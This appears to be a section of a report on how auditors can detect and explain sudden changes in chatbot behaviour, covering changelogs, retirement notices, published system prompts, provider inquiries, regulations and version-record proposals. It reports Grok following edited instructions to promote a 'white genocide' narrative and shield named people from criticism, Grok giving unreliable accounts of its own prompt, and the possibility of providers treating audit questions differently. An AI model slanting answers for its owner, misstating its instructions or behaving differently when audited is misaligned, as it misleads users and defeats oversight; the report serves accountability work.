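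The returned model name is useful mainly when it changes, because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, as happened throughout the five-week change in Claude Fable 5.1 that Facchini measured. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but an auditor who looked only at the responses would have missed it. All these comparisons also assume that the provider does not recognise the audit questions and treat them differently.

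Asking the chatbot what happened can provide a lead but not proof. In May 2025 Grok told users that its prompt had instructed it to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real". *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that Grok is not a reliable source on this, since language models often invent facts. xAI never published the wording, so nobody outside the company can check Grok's account. xAI did confirm an instruction about Musk and Trump that users found in February 2025. An auditor can ask for the instructions in many new chats. Sentences that come back word for word are more likely to be real than ones that change from chat to chat.

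### Changelogs

Many providers publish changelogs (dated lists of changes), but these often cover only one product. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), for example, list changes to the API and developer tools, so an auditor of the Claude apps has to look elsewhere. Changelogs also vary in detail. An entry of 5 November 2026 in Together AI's *Changelog* (2026) gives the numerical precision at which the company runs a new model, which could help explain a small difference between hosts.

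The changelog of Together AI, which hosts open models, confirmed one of the eight changes that Chauvin and colleagues found with B3IT, their method based on tied tokens. On 29 January 2026 the company began sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion. Another entry, from 23 January, records that Together AI had redirected a DeepSeek model to a later version. This may help to explain two more of the eight changes, which B3IT found in the same DeepSeek model at two other hosts, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that those hosts may have made the same replacement, but a competitor's changelog is weak evidence for that. The other five changes remain unexplained.

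A provider's description may understate even a confirmed change. Together AI's *Deprecations* describes the Mistral replacement as "same lineage, upgraded version", whereas Chauvin and colleagues call the new model "entirely different". The distinction matters because Together AI redirects users to an upgrade after three days' notice, but promises not to redirect them automatically to a new model. The page can also be out of date, as it still lists two DeepSeek models as redirecting to DeepSeek-V3.1, which Together AI removed from its shared service in May 2026.

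A provider may have changed a model even if its changelog has no entry for the date of the shift. Facchini coded 43 passages from the documents of OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Together AI, and found that providers usually give dates when they replace or retire a model, but seldom when they change how they run the same model. OpenAI says it changes its server configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but the documents do not date those changes. Anthropic did date one such change, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and the same weights.

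A matching date does not prove that an entry explains a shift. If a provider adds an entry in one week out of four, an unrelated shift has a 25% chance of falling in the same week as an entry. The entry also has to describe something that could plausibly have caused the shift. Political events need the same caution, because a shift on immigration, for example, would coincide with news about immigration in nearly any week.

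### Notice periods

Providers also promise notice before they retire a model. This helps an auditor plan, because retirement ends the model's series of answers. Facchini compared the stated minimum notice periods with what happened to the models in the experiment.

| Provider | Stated minimum notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1 got 3 months, from October 2026 to January 2027 |
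| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411 got 3 months, from February to May 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 was still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Facchini found only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None for stable models | Gemini 2.0 Flash got about 3.5 months |

Facchini could compare only two notices with a promised notice period, and both were half as long as promised. OpenAI may not have broken its own policy, which allows shorter notice for safety or legal compliance, but it gave no reason. The promises also have little legal force. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice in its documentation but not in its commercial terms, and no contract that Facchini read guarantees a stable model or notice of changes. One person did all the coding, with help from a language model. Large customers may also have negotiated better terms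 privately.

These notice periods apply to retiring or replacing a model, so a provider can keep its promise without announcing a new system prompt. Together AI's policy comes closest to covering prompts. If a release includes changes to the system prompt that "noticeably affect outputs", the company treats it as a new model, and customers have to choose to switch. But Together AI decides what counts as noticeable, and it can rewrite the policy.

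### How complete the published system prompts are

A published prompt edit is the most useful document an auditor can find. It shows the exact wording, so the auditor can send the probe questions to the endpoint with the old and new prompts, as the *New York Times* did with Grok. If the shift reappears, the edit could have caused it. The edit remains a possible cause even if the shift doesn't reappear, because Wang, Baumann and colleagues found that adding a chatbot's prompt to the endpoint does not reliably reproduce the chatbot's behaviour.

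xAI promised to publish all of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*. That was in May 2025, and by July the record already had a gap. Willison noticed that it lacked a line that xAI itself had blamed for the antisemitic posts, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The company was updating the record by hand.

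In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly publishing the full system prompts for its Grok products. xAI seems to have stopped since then. According to its project list on GitHub, it last updated the prompts on 18 November 2025, although it updated other projects there as recently as 10 September 2026. Grok's prompts may have stayed the same for almost ten months, but it is more likely that xAI stopped publishing the changes, since it edited the prompt several times in July 2025 alone.

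Willison (2026) calls Anthropic the only major AI company that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. The Future of Life Institute found no published prompts for the leading models of OpenAI, Google or Meta. Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024, and Willison converted it into a form that shows what changed between versions.

But Anthropic's archive is also incomplete. The institute cites Willison's observation that the published text leaves out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. A larger gap is that the archive omits the versions of the prompt used in other chats. When Claude Opus 5 was unusually neutral in September 2026, the published prompt had not changed, so an edit to that version is unlikely, but Anthropic could have edited one of the others.

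### Asking the provider

The last step is to ask the provider about the change. A narrow question, such as whether the provider edited the chatbot's system prompt between two dates, is easier to answer than a request for a full explanation. The auditor should finish collecting the chatbot's answers first, because the provider may reverse the change once asked.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that its researchers asked companies about suspected changes in June and July 2025, when their hourly checks had begun to flag them. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. By the end of the study, these four companies accounted for 23 of the 37 suspected changes, and none had confirmed a specific one. Parasail explained its hardware change to Leshin and colleagues, but a company may find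 it easier to admit a machine failure than an editorial decision.

A company's reply about intent needs more support than its reply about hardware, because the company has an interest in describing an embarrassing change as an accident or one employee's act. The best evidence would be internal, such as records of who made the edit, who reviewed it and what they wrote to each other about its purpose. Outsiders normally see these records only if the company releases them, an employee leaks them, or a court or regulator demands them.

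Without such records, the wording of an instruction is the strongest evidence of purpose. A line protecting two named people from criticism is unlikely to be accidental, so the February 2025 instruction shows what its author wanted, though not whether the company approved. The pattern of answers is weaker evidence. A shift that is confined to one topic and suits the provider's owner is more likely to be deliberate than a shift across every topic. But an auditor who monitors ten contested topics will sometimes see an accidental shift that suits somebody.

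### What current rules require

A few rules relate to the problem. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires the yearly audits of hiring tools, applies to employers. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to monitor the high-risk AI systems they offer. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 set truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as the two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, instructed agencies to write these principles into their contracts. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains an April 2026 contract clause that puts the instruction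 into effect.

| Rule | Who has to act | Would it reveal a sudden change of system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employers | No |
| EU AI Act, duty to monitor high-risk systems | Companies that offer such systems | Only if their own monitoring detects it |
| Vought's memo | Federal agencies | Only if an agency asks for the prompts and for updates |
| Department of Energy clause | The department's contractors | Possibly, but only to the department |

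If a provider changed a model the day after an audit under the New York law, an employer could keep relying on the result for almost a year without knowing about the change.

Facchini sees a similar gap in the AI Act. Under Article 72, a company that builds a high-risk system on somebody else's model must monitor the system for its whole lifetime. Article 25 covers duties along the supply chain but leaves the model under its original provider's control. As Facchini reads the Act, it sets no notice period for changes to that model, so the company has to watch for changes that the provider doesn't have to announce.

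Vought's memo requires agencies to ask vendors for only four things: an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, instructions for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency may also request system prompts and other information if it thinks it needs more. A footnote tells agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for requiring too little scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

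The Department of Energy's clause goes further and requires a contractor to give advance written notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation if the changes are likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. The list does not mention system prompts. A contractor might have to report a new prompt as a change of safety policy, but another part of the clause lets the government request information about "system prompts and safety policies", which suggests that the drafters considered them separate.

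A company also cannot give advance notice of an edit it does not know about. If an employee bypassed review, as xAI said happened in May 2025, the company could report the change only afterwards, which the clause does not explicitly require. The clause does require contractors to re-check their systems for neutrality every year, but a yearly check would probably miss a change that lasted a day or two.

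The department can act without proving intent. The executive order forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments unless those judgments are "readily accessible to the end user", so a provider might defend a slanted instruction on the grounds that it was published. The department's clause also sets a behavioural standard: default answers must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. An auditor's measurement of direction would be relevant evidence under that standard, whatever caused the shift. The department could then demand a correction at no extra cost and, if the contractor failed to make one, withhold payment or stop using the affected functions.

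Neither the clause nor the memo covers the chatbots that the public uses. Both also exempt national security systems, and the clause does not apply to the department's contracts with outside organisations to manage and operate its facilities.

### Proposals and providers' reasons for reserve

Facchini proposes that every answer come with a version record. The record would list the model the user requested, the model that answered, and a fingerprint, which is a code that identifies the configuration. This would have revealed Google's redirect immediately. The record would also need to identify the system prompt to reveal an edit like the one to Grok in May 2025, because a prompt can change while the model stays the same.

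After finding the gap in xAI's record, Willison suggested that the company's archive should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. An automatic archive could also capture an edit by an employee who bypassed review, as long as the employee could not bypass the archive too. A provider that wanted to keep its wording secret could instead publish a hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one word is edited. Outsiders would learn when the prompt changed but not how. The provider would have to leave routinely changing parts, such as the date, out of the hashed text, or the hash would change every day.

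A new fingerprint could also trigger an audit, since Facchini favours auditing models when they change. Doing this instead of auditing on a fixed yearly date would close much of the gap in the New York law, but only for changes that the provider reveals, so Facchini recommends requiring providers to announce them. If a provider doesn't announce a change, the hourly endpoint checks could trigger the audit, unless the change was made only to the chatbot.

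Providers have some good reasons to withhold information about changes. They sometimes change a model to block a newly discovered way around its safety training, and attackers would learn from advance notice that the weakness was still open. A published prompt can help competitors, and the test that Kröger and Barkett adapted was designed to detect copied prompts. In his memo, Vought accepts part of this concern and tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as weights, where practicable. If changes are frequent, a company like Nebius might also have to publish so many notices that nobody would read them.

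These are stronger reasons against advance notice and full disclosure than against publishing a dated record afterwards. An attacker gains little from learning that a provider changed its prompt on a given day, and a competitor cannot recover a prompt from its hash. Anthropic has also published prompts for more than two years and is still one of the leading AI companies, so the commercial cost of openness is probably modest. Routine changes would be less of a problem if software could read the record, because an auditor would need to look only at the entries that coincide with a shift in the answers.
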